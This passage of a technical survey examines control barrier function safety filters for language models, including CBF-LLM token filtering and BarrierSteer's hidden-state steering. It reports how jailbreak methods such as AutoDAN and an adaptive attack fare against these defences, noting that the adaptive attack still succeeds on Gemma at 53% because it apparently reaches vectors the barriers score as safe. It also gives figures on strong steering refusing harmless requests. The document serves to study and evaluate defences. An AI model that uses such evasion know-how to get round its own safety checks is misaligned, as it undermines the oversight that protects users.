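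Silvestre and colleagues leave controller design out of scope and report no experiments. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, who include Silvestre and both co-authors, still present the result in their 2026 survey as holding for almost every choice of weights under mild assumptions. Singh and colleagues ran the first numerical test, using the filter as a baseline for their own method, which also enforces a fixed safety margin. They simulated two tokens on a circle with one attention head, no disturbances and suitable starting states. In 150 trials, the last token never crossed the toxicity threshold.

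## Barriers learned from a language model's hidden states

The first-token filter takes its toxicity classifier as given. No formula defines harmful text the way a distance formula defines the safe set for a car, so researchers have to learn the barrier from labelled examples. The earliest barrier filter for language models applied a learned classifier to the text. Later methods apply one to the model's hidden states, which takes much less computation but makes it harder to work out what the guarantee means for the text.

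### Filtering the next token

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) takes the text so far as the state and builds the barrier from an existing sentiment classifier. The classifier gives each text negative, neutral and positive scores that sum to one. The barrier h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so the safe set contains the texts classified as positive. The language model was Llama 3, with 8 billion weights.

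At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The filter works down the list from the most likely token and accepts a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − α) × h(text)

If the current text scores 0.5, α = 0.3 requires a score of at least 0.35 after the next token, and α = 0.8 requires at least 0.1. With α = 1, the filter is a blacklist that rejects a token only if it makes the text unsafe. Once the filter has accepted a preset number of tokens, it rescales their probabilities to sum to one and samples the next token. Miyaoka and Inoue report that the barrier condition reduced the number of interventions needed to keep the text positive.

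Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove that removing the rejected tokens and rescaling the rest is the smallest change that always satisfies the condition. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the accepted tokens originally had a total probability of 0.8, the divergence is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

This filter's dynamics are known exactly, because appending a token to a text gives exactly one new text, which the filter scores before adding the token. If the starting text is safe and the filter finds an acceptable token at every step, the classifier's score never becomes negative. However, neither paper proves that an acceptable token always exists, and the algorithm keeps searching until it finds enough acceptable tokens.

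The classifier must run once for each candidate token, so finding 30 acceptable tokens takes at least 30 runs per output token. Miyaoka and Inoue also note that a classifier trained on complete texts may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". One version of their method generates several tokens at a time and scores only the end of each block. This lets a sentence recover from a bad start, but the guarantee then covers only the ends of the blocks.

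*RBCBF* (2026) adds the option of rolling the text back and correcting the token probabilities. It treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk that accumulated along the way, and uses an estimate of that risk to choose where to intervene. The motivation is that adversarial prompts can draw a model back into the same unsafe response after a purely local correction.

### Training on hidden vectors

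By its middle layers, a language model has already computed a detailed representation of the text. A small network can score that representation with far less compute than a separate language model needs to process the text. BarrierSteer, the method by Tran and colleagues, learns barriers on z(t), the vector at layer 20 for the t-th generated token.

Tran and colleagues took 320 training requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, applied nine attack methods designed to get past a model's safety training, and recorded the responses. A separate classifier labelled each response as harmful or harmless, and every vector in a response was given that response's label, which produced about 2.75 million labelled vectors per model. About 54% of the vectors from Ministral-8B were labelled harmful, compared with fewer than 4% of those from Llama2-7B, which resists most of these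 attacks even without a filter.

Each barrier is a five-layer network that turns a vector into a single number. The standard version trains four barriers together and counts a vector as safe if all four are zero or positive. The training loss adds up these penalties:

for a safe vector: the sum over the barriers of max(0, −h_k(z))  
for an unsafe vector: max(0, lowest h_k(z) + ε)

These penalties are hinge losses, which are zero when the sign is right and grow in proportion to the error when it is wrong. The margin ε requires an unsafe vector's lowest score to be at or below −ε. With ε = 0.1, an unsafe vector whose lowest score is 0.2 adds 0.3 to the loss, and one whose lowest score is −0.3 adds nothing. An unsafe vector only has to violate one barrier, so the four barriers can specialize in different kinds of harm.

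Labelling whole responses is crude, because the opening words of a harmful answer may be harmless. But it also gives the barrier some ability to predict harm, since it learns to recognize the beginnings of answers that later turn harmful. These predictions reflect how the model usually continues, not whether an intervention could still prevent the harm. Reachability methods such as BRT-Align are built around predicting future harm.

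### Why a classifier is not yet a barrier

The hinge losses depend only on the value of h at the training vectors. A control barrier function also has to satisfy a condition on how h can change, which the labels contain no information about. In the earlier system x' = x + u, with u limited to ±0.5, a perfect classifier for x ≤ 1 labels x = 0.8 as safe. The label is correct at that moment, but no allowed input can keep x from eventually exceeding 1.

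The filter also uses the gradient of h, which the losses don't control directly. Two networks can classify every training vector correctly and still have different gradients, so they would correct the same vector in different directions. If the gradient is very small, the correction can become very large.

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) separates states that are already unsafe from irrecoverable ones, which are safe now but will become unsafe whatever the controller does. A network is trained to predict a total reward, with one point for each step outside the unsafe region and later points discounted by 1% per step. A state that can stay safe forever is worth 100 points, while one that must become unsafe within ten steps is worth at most 9.6. If every irrecoverable state becomes unsafe within a known number of steps, a threshold between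 the two values turns the exact prediction into a valid barrier.

A learned prediction may still be wrong. In tests on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, one network kept the pole up for an average of 493 out of 500 steps, yet its barrier met the barrier conditions at only 48% of sampled states. Good behaviour in ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that a learned barrier is valid. Bounding the network's output raised the share of states that met the conditions to 75%, but the share that the barrier counted as safe fell from 77% to 48%.

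### Extracting a certified subset

If a learned barrier is not valid everywhere, it may still be valid on part of its safe set. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, look for such a part when the controller is fixed and the system moves in discrete steps. In this report's sign convention, their condition is

h(next state) ≥ γ × h(current state)

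for some γ that is zero or positive.

Their algorithm first finds a region where this inequality holds, using existing tools that bound a network's output. It then looks for a connected piece of the learned safe set that lies entirely within that region. The learned barrier has only one hidden layer, and its activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the barrier is linear on each of many flat-sided regions, which the algorithm can enumerate.

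The discrete steps require one more check. Suppose a learned barrier is positive on the interval from 0 to 1 and also, by mistake, on the interval from 3 to 4. A continuous trajectory would have to pass through states where the barrier is negative to get from one interval to the other, but a discrete trajectory can jump between them. The algorithm therefore checks that no step from the certified piece lands in another piece where the barrier is positive. Any set it returns is forward invariant, but the algorithm may fail to find one.

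This method doesn't carry over directly to BarrierSteer. Vaisi and colleagues assume the system's dynamics are a known network with the same simple activation function, and that the next state depends only on the current one. BarrierSteer's barriers are deeper networks with smooth activations, and even the smallest model tested has vectors of 1,536 numbers. The next vector also depends on the whole text so far, and on chance if the model samples its tokens.

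### What an error in the latent model costs

A designer who can't analyse the full state might work with a smaller latent vector and an approximate model of how it changes. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how much of a guarantee still holds under this approximation.

Let e be the largest difference between the latent vector's true velocity and the velocity that the model predicts. Suppose also that h changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the barrier condition holds for the latent model with gain α, the true system satisfies only

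h' ≥ −αh − L × e

The value of h can then fall as low as −L × e/α, by the argument used earlier for model error. The system is still safe if every latent vector with h at or above that level represents only safe states. With L = 1 and e = 0.05, the level is −0.05 when the gain α is 1, but −5 when α is 0.01. The same bound holds for discrete steps, with e as the largest error in the predicted next vector.

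The latent vector may also leave out information that matters for safety. If a safe state and an unsafe state have the same latent vector, the designer has to count that vector as unsafe. This could affect BarrierSteer, whose barriers receive only the current token's vector. The model's next tokens also depend on earlier tokens, so two texts with nearly the same vector at layer 20 could continue differently.

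Lutkus and colleagues list several ways to verify the latent barrier, including logic solvers, bounds on network outputs and statistical tests. Their theorem then transfers the result to the original system, provided that e has a known bound over the whole region of interest.

### The correction at each token

BarrierSteer corrects the vector at most once per token. It estimates the current velocity as the difference between the last two vectors,

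v = z(t) − z(t−1)

and assumes that it can set this velocity freely, so that z' = u. Time here is decoding time, and one unit is one token. If any barrier is negative at z(t), the filter finds the velocity u closest to v that satisfies

∇h(z(t)) · u ≥ −α × h(z(t))

and replaces z(t) with z(t−1) + u. When there are several barriers, the standard version first merges them into one. The explicit safety filter formula then gives the solution, with the gradient of h in place of L_g h.

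For example, suppose the vector is a single number z, with h = 1 − z, and it moves from 0.8 to 1.2. Then v = 0.4 and h = −0.2. With α = 0.01, the condition is u ≤ −0.002, so the new value is 0.8 − 0.002 = 0.798, which is safe. The correction reverses the whole step and moves the vector slightly further into the safe set.

The theorem by Tran and colleagues describes a different movement. Its proof treats u as a velocity that starts from z(t), where the filter evaluates the barrier. In the example, that would reduce the violation by only about 1%, from 0.2 to 0.198. The algorithm instead adds u to z(t−1). For a linear barrier, whenever the filter has to change the velocity, the corrected score is

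h(z(t−1)) − α × h(z(t))

which is slightly better than the previous token's score. This may explain why very small values of α work well in the experiments.

One correction may not be enough. If the previous value in the example had been 1.1, the corrected value would be 1.098, which is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues confirm that a single update does not guarantee a safe vector. The learned barriers are also nonlinear, and successive tokens can have very different vectors, so a gradient at z(t) may poorly predict the score after the correction.

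In an ordinary barrier filter, a larger gain α delays the correction. BarrierSteer corrects a vector only when a barrier is negative, so α affects only unsafe vectors, and a larger α always strengthens the correction.

### Full control of a vector that does not persist

Under the assumption z' = u, almost any smooth classifier h is a control barrier function, because the filter can raise h by moving z along the gradient of h, as long as that gradient is not zero at an unsafe vector. The filter by Silvestre and colleagues has far less control because it moves only the first token, which can lose its influence on the last token.

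BarrierSteer avoids that difficulty by assuming dynamics that a language model doesn't have. A correction to z(t) does not carry over to z(t+1) the way a car's change in position carries over to the next moment, because the model computes the next token's vector from the first layer up. In a standard transformer, the correction comes after the first 20 layers, so it can influence z(t+1) only by changing which token the model chooses. If the correction doesn't change that choice, the next vector at layer 20 is exactly what it would have been without the correction.

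The correction has a lasting effect in the layers above, where later tokens attend to the corrected vector, but the barrier doesn't measure anything in those layers. Forward invariance under z' = u is therefore a property of the approximation. Applying the result by Lutkus and colleagues would require a bound on the difference between the actual next vector and the one the approximation predicts. Tran and colleagues do not provide one, and they say the approximation is meant to hold only for a single step. In practice, safety depends on rechecking the barriers at every token.

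### Results on four models

The closest earlier method is SaP, which Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause introduced in 2025. It converts the hidden vector into 16,384 features and learns 30 linear constraints on them. When a vector violates a constraint, SaP uses 100 steps of gradient descent to search for a nearby vector with smaller violations.

Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on four small open models released in 2023 and 2024. They used 80 HarmBench requests that were not in the training data, combined with the same nine attack methods, none of which adapts to the defence. A tenth attack, not used in training, does adapt, searching for a successful prompt while the defence is running. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful response.

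| Model | Nine attacks, no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

BarrierSteer reduces the average success rates of the nine attacks to 1.28% or less. An ablation on Gemma indicates that the direction of the correction matters, as well as the ability to detect unsafe vectors. When the same learned barriers only triggered a fixed correction, attack success rates were 18.17% with one standard method and 12.50% with another.

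The averages hide some variation between training runs. One of the nine attacks, AutoDAN, succeeded against Ministral in 6.5% of attempts on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.53 points. These figures are possible only if the attack failed completely in four runs and succeeded in 32.5% of attempts in the fifth. Someone who trains a single barrier could therefore get one as weak as the fifth.

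The adaptive attack, however, still succeeds 53% of the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Its success rate stayed between 53% and 73% at all seven steering strengths tested. If the barriers were flagging the vectors these attacks produce, a stronger correction should have helped. It is more likely that many successful attacks reach vectors that the barriers score as safe.

A simpler method, which removes one fixed direction from the hidden vector, reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on Gemma to 32%, but it also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.22% to 49.51%. On Llama, instructions reminding the model to be responsible reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, close to BarrierSteer's 1.6%. However, with these instructions Llama refused 68% of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark, compared with 43.36% under BarrierSteer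 and 41.60% with no defence.

### Speed

For each token that needs steering, BarrierSteer takes 2.40 milliseconds and SaP takes 190.67. SaP still takes 139.97 milliseconds with one optimization step instead of 100, so most of its time does not depend on the number of steps. A better implementation might narrow the gap. Solving BarrierSteer's quadratic program without merging the barriers takes 33.77 milliseconds.

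The difference is smaller over a whole response, because the per-token figures include only the steering, and only on tokens that trigger it. Generating one set of test responses with Qwen took 35.27 seconds without a defence, 39.44 with BarrierSteer (about 12% longer) and 102.05 with SaP.

### Strength and side effects

The next table shows how steering strength affects Qwen. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. All figures are percentages.

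| Strength α | Nine attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.89 | 62.00 | 27.60 | 55.69 | 24.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 56.80 | 28.00 | 55.72 | 13.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 | 55.65 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 12.67 | 60.13 | 50.24 | 12.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 69.73 | 43.59 | 10.69 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 76.93 | 37.80 | 7.25 |

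The weakest setting already stops almost all of the nine attacks, so stronger settings mainly help against the adaptive attack. A setting that resists that attack almost completely also refuses about 70% of harmless requests.

Tran and colleagues say they chose α = 0.01 for the main comparison because it keeps side effects small. But only Qwen's results match that setting. The figures for the other three models are the same as in their separate tests at α = 0.1, so no single α tested gives all the results in the main comparison. At 0.01, the nine attacks would succeed against Ministral 8.57% of the time, and the adaptive attack would succeed against Gemma 73% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. At 0.1, Qwen refuses 60% of harmless requests.

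The safe range for the strength α can also be narrow. When α rises from 0.1 to 0.2, Ministral's GSM8K score falls from 62.55% to 10.29%, and its refusals of harmless requests rise from about 21% to 68%. A designer would have to tune α separately for each model and check that model's ordinary performance each time.

At the chosen settings, Gemma and Llama keep nearly all of their MMLU and GSM8K scores. Qwen's GSM8K score falls by almost half, from 24.94% to 12.95%, although Tran and colleagues describe it as maintained. Most of this fall seems more likely to come from something the barrier method shares with other steering methods, such as the way the code modifies the model or runs the test, than from the barrier corrections themselves. The score is about the same at one-tenth of the strength, and SaP and two methods that use a fixed direction all score between 12.4% and 13.2%.

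### Merging many barriers

A safety policy may cover many kinds of harm, each with its own training data. BarrierSteer merges barriers h_1 to h_K into a single smooth function with the log-sum-exp formula:

B = −(1/κ) × ln(e^(−κ h_1) + … + e^(−κ h_K))

B is never higher than the lowest of the individual barriers, so B ≥ 0 ensures that all of them are satisfied. B can be lower than that minimum by as much as ln(K)/κ. For example, two barriers with values 0.1 and 0.5 give B ≈ 0.1 when κ = 100. When κ = 1, they give B ≈ −0.41, so the merged barrier excludes a vector that satisfies both individual barriers.

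Tran and colleagues tested merging on Qwen with 14 barriers, each trained on one category of harm such as fraud or cyberattacks. Without a defence, 22.77% of responses to 1,120 test prompts were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and all 14 merged with κ = 0.01 reduced it to 0.86%. The cyberattack barrier alone reduced the rate across all categories to 3.12%. The barriers may therefore detect something harmful answers share, such as complying with the request rather than refusing it.

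The 0.86% result depends on a very small κ. With κ = 50, B is almost exactly the lowest barrier, but 7.59% of responses were harmful, which is worse than the average for a single barrier. Tran and colleagues suggest that a small κ helps by taking more categories into account at once. Another possible reason is that a small κ leads to larger corrections. With 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, the gap ln(K)/κ can reach 264, and B is negative unless the individual values average at least 264. Unless the networks produce values that large, any correction is meant to raise B by a very large amount, and this experiment used the full strength of α = 1.

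Excessive correction can reduce the harmful rate by making the model's answers useless. In a separate test with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced Gemma's MMLU score from 71.04% to 44.28%. At both values of κ, the nine attacks always failed and the adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time. The experiment with 14 barriers measured only the harmful rate, so it does not show whether the model could still answer ordinary questions.

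The unmerged quadratic program is better evidence than the merged version that separately trained barriers can work together. It enforces each of the 14 conditions without the extra margin, and 1.82% of responses were harmful when it was used. But it slows down as the number of barriers grows. With 60 barriers, one correction took 275 milliseconds, compared with 9 milliseconds for the merged version.

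### From a safe vector to harmless text

The corrected velocity in BarrierSteer provably satisfies the condition on B. Under z' = u, a safe vector therefore stays safe, and the violation of an unsafe one shrinks. Tran and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem is not a worst-case guarantee about text. A vector that the barriers accept still passes through the remaining layers and token selection, and the resulting text may be harmful.

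Errors in the training labels also affect the barriers. The same HarmBench classifier labelled the training responses and judged the test responses, so if it misses some kind of harm, the barriers are trained to treat that harm as safe and the reported success rates do not count it. Human ratings or an unrelated classifier would give a more independent measure.

A text filter such as CBF-LLM relies on fewer assumptions because its guarantee applies to the score of the text the user will read. It still depends on the classifier, which could score a fluent threat as positive. BarrierSteer gains speed by scoring hidden vectors instead, so its guarantee applies less directly to the text. Tran and colleagues cite recent work in which classifiers on hidden vectors detect unsafe output in production-grade systems for leading models, which suggests that such scores can be accurate enough to be useful.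 They do not consider BarrierSteer ready for production, and testing it on leading models would require access to those models' hidden vectors.

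## From continuous depth to a finite number of layers

The theorems behind the filters for neural ODEs and for a transformer's first token assume that the state moves continuously. But a language model has a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*), and each layer moves the state in a single jump. A jump can carry the state out of the safe set even if the barrier condition held just before it, so a guarantee for the differential equation does not automatically cover the network.

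### Large steps in the two-variable example

Suppose a network follows the two-variable system in Euler steps of size s, and the filter with both gains equal to 2 runs once per step. When the filter binds, meaning that it has to lower the proposed input, the barriers change as follows:

next h1 = (1 − 2s) × h1  
next h = (1 − 2s) × h + s × h1

When the filter does not bind, the next h1 is at least this large and the second line stays the same. For steps s up to 1/2, 1 − 2s is nonnegative, so h and h1 stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative. Starting from (0.8, 0.3), a step of 1/4 takes q to 0.625 and a step of 1/2 takes it to 0.95. Larger steps of 0.6 and 1 take q past its limit, to 1.08 and 1.6.

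No input could have prevented this, because the next value of q is q + s(−q + 2p), which does not contain u. The input affects q only after two steps.

The same calculation works for any linear h. With gain γ and step s, the condition h' ≥ −γh makes the next value at least (1 − γs)h, which is safe if γs ≤ 1. A second-order barrier needs this for both gains, and h1 must also be linear. With a step of 1, the largest gain is therefore 1, which certifies only the states with p ≤ 1/2 and q ≤ 1. This is correct here because a step of 1 replaces q with 2p.

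An ordinary transformer has no explicit step size. Farid treats each layer as a step of size 1, but we could also set the step to 1/100 and make the rate of change 100 times larger. If we also multiply the gain by 100, the product gain × step stays the same. This product is the share of the remaining margin h that one layer may use up.

### When the barrier is curved

Most useful barriers are nonlinear. For example, let h = 1 − x² − y², so that the safe set is a disc, and suppose the state is at (1, 0) and moving along the edge at speed 1. Then h' = 0, which satisfies the barrier condition. A continuous trajectory that keeps turning stays on the circle, but a straight step of size s lands at (1, s), where h = −s².

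In general, if the second derivative of h in any direction is at most C in size and the state moves at speed v, then

next h ≥ (1 − γs) × h − ½C × (s × v)²

One layer moves the state a distance of s × v, so the loss grows with the square of that distance. If γs ≤ 1 and v never exceeds v_max, h can't fall below −Csv_max²/(2γ) for a state that starts safe. In the disc, with steps of 1/32, a top speed of 1 and a gain of 1, h stays at or above −0.031, which keeps the state within about 1.016 of the centre.

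The designer can remove this small violation by adding the curvature term to the condition as a margin:

h' ≥ −γh + ½Csv²

Since v depends on u, the inequality is now quadratic in u instead of linear, but finding the nearest acceptable input is still a convex problem. Getting a value for C may be harder, because for the first-token filter the designer would need to bound the curvature of h1, which involves third derivatives of the toxicity classifier.

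### Known weights and learned weights

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a network can correspond to a differential equation. In one, the designer starts from an equation whose weights are a known function of depth and gives each layer the weights at its own depth. Standard numerical analysis then applies. If the activation function is smooth, the weights are bounded, and solutions exist up to the final depth, a network with enough layers will approximate the equation as closely as desired for all starting states in a closed and bounded set.

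Sander, Ablin and Peyré, in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give an explicit bound. For N layers with steps of 1/N,

distance from the equation's solution ≤ (A/N) × (e^K − 1)/(2K)

Here K is the Lipschitz constant of the rate of change, and A is the largest acceleration in the region the state passes through. For dq/dt = −q + 2 starting from q = 0, K is 1 and A is 2, so the bound is about 1.72/N. With four layers, the bound is 0.43 and the actual error is 0.10.

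A designer could transfer the safety guarantee by keeping a margin equal to this distance times the steepest slope of h. But the exponential quickly makes that margin too large to be useful. With K = 10, the bound on the distance is about 1,100 × A/N. The step-by-step argument above has no exponential because it tracks h from one layer to the next instead of comparing two whole trajectories.

In the other case, which is the usual one, training sets the weights of each layer, and neighbouring layers need not be similar. The acceleration A includes the effect of weights changing with depth, so if neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount however large N is, A grows in proportion to N and the bound stops shrinking.

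In one of Sander and colleagues' counterexamples, each of the N layers adds θ²/N to the state, and θ alternates between −1 and 1 from layer to layer. Since θ² is always 1, the whole network adds 1. In a differential equation where θ moves back and forth between −1 and 1 at constant speed, θ² averages 1/3, so the equation adds only 1/3, and the gap stays the same however many layers the network has.

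Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe two ways to restore convergence for learned weights. Older results from optimal control assume that the best continuous weights are Lipschitz in depth. A more recent method penalizes weights during training if they change too quickly from layer to layer.

### Evidence from trained networks

In 2022, Sander and colleagues proved that a residual network with N linear layers approaches an ODE at a rate of 1/N if the initial loss is small and neighbouring layers start out similar. Gradient descent then keeps the layers similar during training. Sander and colleagues also tried to train ResNet-101 on ImageNet by recovering the states of earlier layers from later ones, as if running an ODE backwards. This failed even though they used the method in only one 23-block stage. In their theory, the method needs many layers but not smooth weights, so the steps were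 probably too large.

Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, extended the theorem to nonlinear layers with smooth activation functions. GELU is one such function, a smooth version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and judged by eye from plots whether the weights varied smoothly across layers.

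| Activation | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Practitioners normally start training from independent random weights, which never produced smooth layers in these tests. The only smooth network in the table was also the least accurate.

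A differential equation can still describe a network whose weights jump from layer to layer. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that the random differences can average out over many layers. The state then follows a "mean ODE", whose rate of change is the average over the distribution of weights at each depth. With L layers and M units per layer, such as neurons or attention heads, the error is of order 1/L + 1/√(LM). In a small experiment with ten training examples, the measured error was close to 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), or about 0.024 for 100 layers of one unit each. Halving the second term takes four times as many layers.

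This result requires each unit's contribution to be scaled by about 1/(LM), a scaling that ordinary transformers don't use. It may be practical, though. Chizat cites experiments by Dey and colleagues in which transformers in this regime performed very well at large-scale language modelling.

In the closest result for transformers, *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, Gibson and Reisinger (2026) prove convergence to an ODE under AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models. Their error bound covers every starting state in a bounded region and does not grow with the number of tokens. A safety guarantee for arbitrary prompts would need both properties. However, the bound applies to an average over random starting weights, so a particular trained model could be further from the ODE.

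Their transformer also has no feedforward part or normalisation and, unlike the models behind chatbots, it lets tokens receive information from later ones. Gibson and Reisinger point out that scaling each layer by 1/√L instead of 1/L leads to a stochastic differential equation, in which randomness remains however many layers there are. A barrier for such an equation often bounds only the probability of a violation.

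Measurements on ordinary language models give little support for a smooth flow. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) found no clear pattern in how the attention matrices of standard transformers change from layer to layer. Farid studied Pythia, a family of small open models, and found that training makes each layer stretch small differences between states more. Training also makes neighbouring layers less aligned in the directions they stretch. The greater stretching suggests a larger K in the error bound. The weaker alignment means that the stretching compounds less than in the worst case, but it also suggests that neighbouring layers do different things. For these models, it seems safer to impose the condition on the layers themselves than to assume that they approximate a differential equation.

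### Barrier conditions for jumps

A discrete-time CBF does this with the condition that Gadginmath and colleagues use for generative models:

next h ≥ (1 − a) × h

where a, their γ × step, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The guarantee then holds at every layer, however large the jumps are and however much the weights vary.

With a finite number of layers, the optimization problem is harder because the inequality is usually not linear in u. The next value of h depends on u through the network's nonlinear computation or through a nonlinear classifier.

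If the input takes two steps to reach h, the designer can build a second barrier as before:

w = next h − (1 − a) × h

and require that the next w be at least (1 − b) × w, with b also greater than 0 and at most 1. In the two-variable example with a = 2s, w is simply s × h1. With a step of 1 and a = 1, w is 1 − 2p. At (0.8, 0.3) this is −0.6, so the condition correctly rejects a state that no input can save.

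For first-token control, the filter would have to compute the last token's vector two layers ahead for each candidate input. This takes less computation than running two full layers per candidate, because only the first token depends on the candidate in the first layer, and the filter needs only the last token's update in the second.

Sampled-data margins address a different situation, in which the state moves continuously but the filter updates only at intervals. Examples are a robot and a neural ODE whose solver takes several small steps between filter updates. The barrier condition may hold at one update and fail before the next, so the margin has to cover the most that h' + γh could fall between them.

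In the earlier one-variable system x' = x + u with safe set x ≤ 1, a filter with gain 5 accepted u = 0 at x = 0.8, and x reached 1.03 a quarter of a unit of time later. While u is held constant, h' + 5h changes at −6 times the speed of x. To allow for this change between updates, the filter needs a margin of 6 × ¼ × the highest speed during the interval. With this margin, the filter requires u ≤ −0.46, and x reaches only 0.90 before the next update. An exact calculation shows that u ≤ −0.10 would keep x below 1 until then. The filter's limit is stricter because it uses a worst-case bound instead of computing the trajectory.

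### Transformers built with continuous depth

Another remedy is to design the model so that the differential equation describes it well. In Tong and colleagues' model, a small network takes the depth time as input and produces the weights of the attention and feedforward parts, so the weights vary smoothly with depth by construction.

They compared it with standard models of the same depth and vector size on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

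| Standard model | Its perplexity | Continuous-depth version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 22.60 | 22.06 |
| GPT-medium | 17.85 | 17.67 |
| GPT-large | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B | 10.17 | 9.68 |

Smooth weights therefore did not reduce accuracy here, unlike in the results on small images. But the continuous model has many more parameters during training, up to 1.86 billion for the medium version compared with 345 million for GPT-medium. After training, the designer can compute each layer's weights once and store them, so generating text takes about as much computation as with a standard model.

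Tong and colleagues also trained models with 18 steps and then fine-tuned them with 9, 12, 18 or 24. With light fine-tuning, the versions with 12 or more steps had lower perplexity than a 24-layer GPT model. Being able to change the number of steps after training is useful, but these results are weak evidence that 18 steps follow the equation closely, because fine-tuning can correct errors caused by changing the step size.

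Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, tested this more directly. Jemley replaced the two middle layers of a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters with a neural ODE, solved in four Euler steps. Switching to a precise adaptive solver changed the trajectory by only 0.068%. The model took 507 milliseconds per batch, about the same as the standard model's 520.

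This agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy. Training lasted only 500 steps, and a learned factor of 0.065 kept the motion in the ODE block small. The block also has no attention, so tokens do not affect one another inside it, which rules out control through the first token there.

The block has its own control input, which Jemley trained to steer sentiment. For the prompt "The movie was", the model gave "good" a probability of 98.0% under positive control and "bad" a probability of 88.1% under negative control. "Good" already had a probability of 91.4% with the control at zero, so the negative result is more informative.

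A barrier filter could use this input, but the simple formula would not apply, because the input enters a nonlinear network and the system is therefore not control-affine. The designer could instead let the filter set the input's rate of change, as invariance propagation does for hidden weights. The designer would also need to repeat the comparison between solvers with the filter running, because a high gain adds fast motion. With four steps of 1/4, the gain × step rule allows a gain of at most 4.

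### From the last vector to the next token

Even if the network is continuous, text generation is not, because a decoding rule has to pick one token from the probabilities that the last vector gives. This step breaks the continuity that the error bounds rely on. If the rule always takes the most likely token, two nearly identical vectors can lie on either side of a tie and produce different words. A tiny numerical error in the last layer can then change the rest of the text.

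If the rule samples at random, the same vector can produce different words. A state may count as safe because its most likely token is harmless, yet still give a harmful token a probability of 1%. If every token in a 500-token answer carried that risk independently, the answer would contain at least one harmful token 99.3% of the time. Restricting the choice to the most probable tokens, as many decoding rules do, can remove some of these cases.

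Farid notes that the state grows with every token and never returns to an earlier value, so results about long-run behaviour apply only to part of it, such as the most recent tokens. The immediate problem for a barrier is that each pass starts with new values of h and h1, as already noted for the first-token filter.

A system that alternates between continuous motion and jumps is called a hybrid system, and its certificate needs a separate condition on the jumps. Here, every token the decoding rule might pick would have to start the next pass inside the certified set. Miyaoka and Inoue's text filter makes a similar check when it scores each candidate token before accepting it. Combining such a check with a depth-time filter would cover both the jumps and the continuous motion, but would require evaluating several candidates for every token.

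*N-ODE Transformer* (2020) uses a solver with adaptive step sizes, so when the model generates text, each new token may need the earlier tokens' vectors at depths where they were never computed. The model would have to interpolate between stored values, which adds another error. The paper's experiments avoided this problem by using a transformer that reads text but does not generate it. Fixed steps, as in Jemley's training setup, also avoid it because every pass evaluates the tokens at the same depths.

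## Reachability analysis

A second-order barrier can reject states that could still be kept safe, such as (1, 0.5) in the two-variable example when both gains are 2. Reachability analysis computes the possible trajectories, or sets that contain them, and if the system is small enough, it can determine exactly whether such states can be kept safe.

### Forward sets and backward tubes

The forward reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at time t, given a set of starting states and a set of allowed inputs. Suppose u in the two-variable example must stay between −1 and 1. If the system starts at (1, 0.5), q can be anywhere between 0.88 and 1.30 after 0.5 time units, so the forward reachable set contains both safe and unsafe states.

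That is a problem if the input u is an unknown disturbance, because the state could then become unsafe. If our own controller chooses u, the state stays safe as long as the controller brakes.

A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the system enters the unsafe region at some moment within a given time, whatever the controller does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats the general case as a game between a controller and a disturbance. The disturbance can react to the controller's current input but can't foresee later ones. This gives it a slight advantage, so a state outside the tube is safe even in the worst case.

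A backward reachable *set* contains only the states that end up in the unsafe region at exactly the final time. The corresponding tube also contains states that enter the unsafe region but leave it before the final time.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

To compute the tube, we give each state a number. Let T be the final time, and define the value function as

V(x, t) = the maximum over allowed inputs of the lowest h(x(s)) for s between t and T

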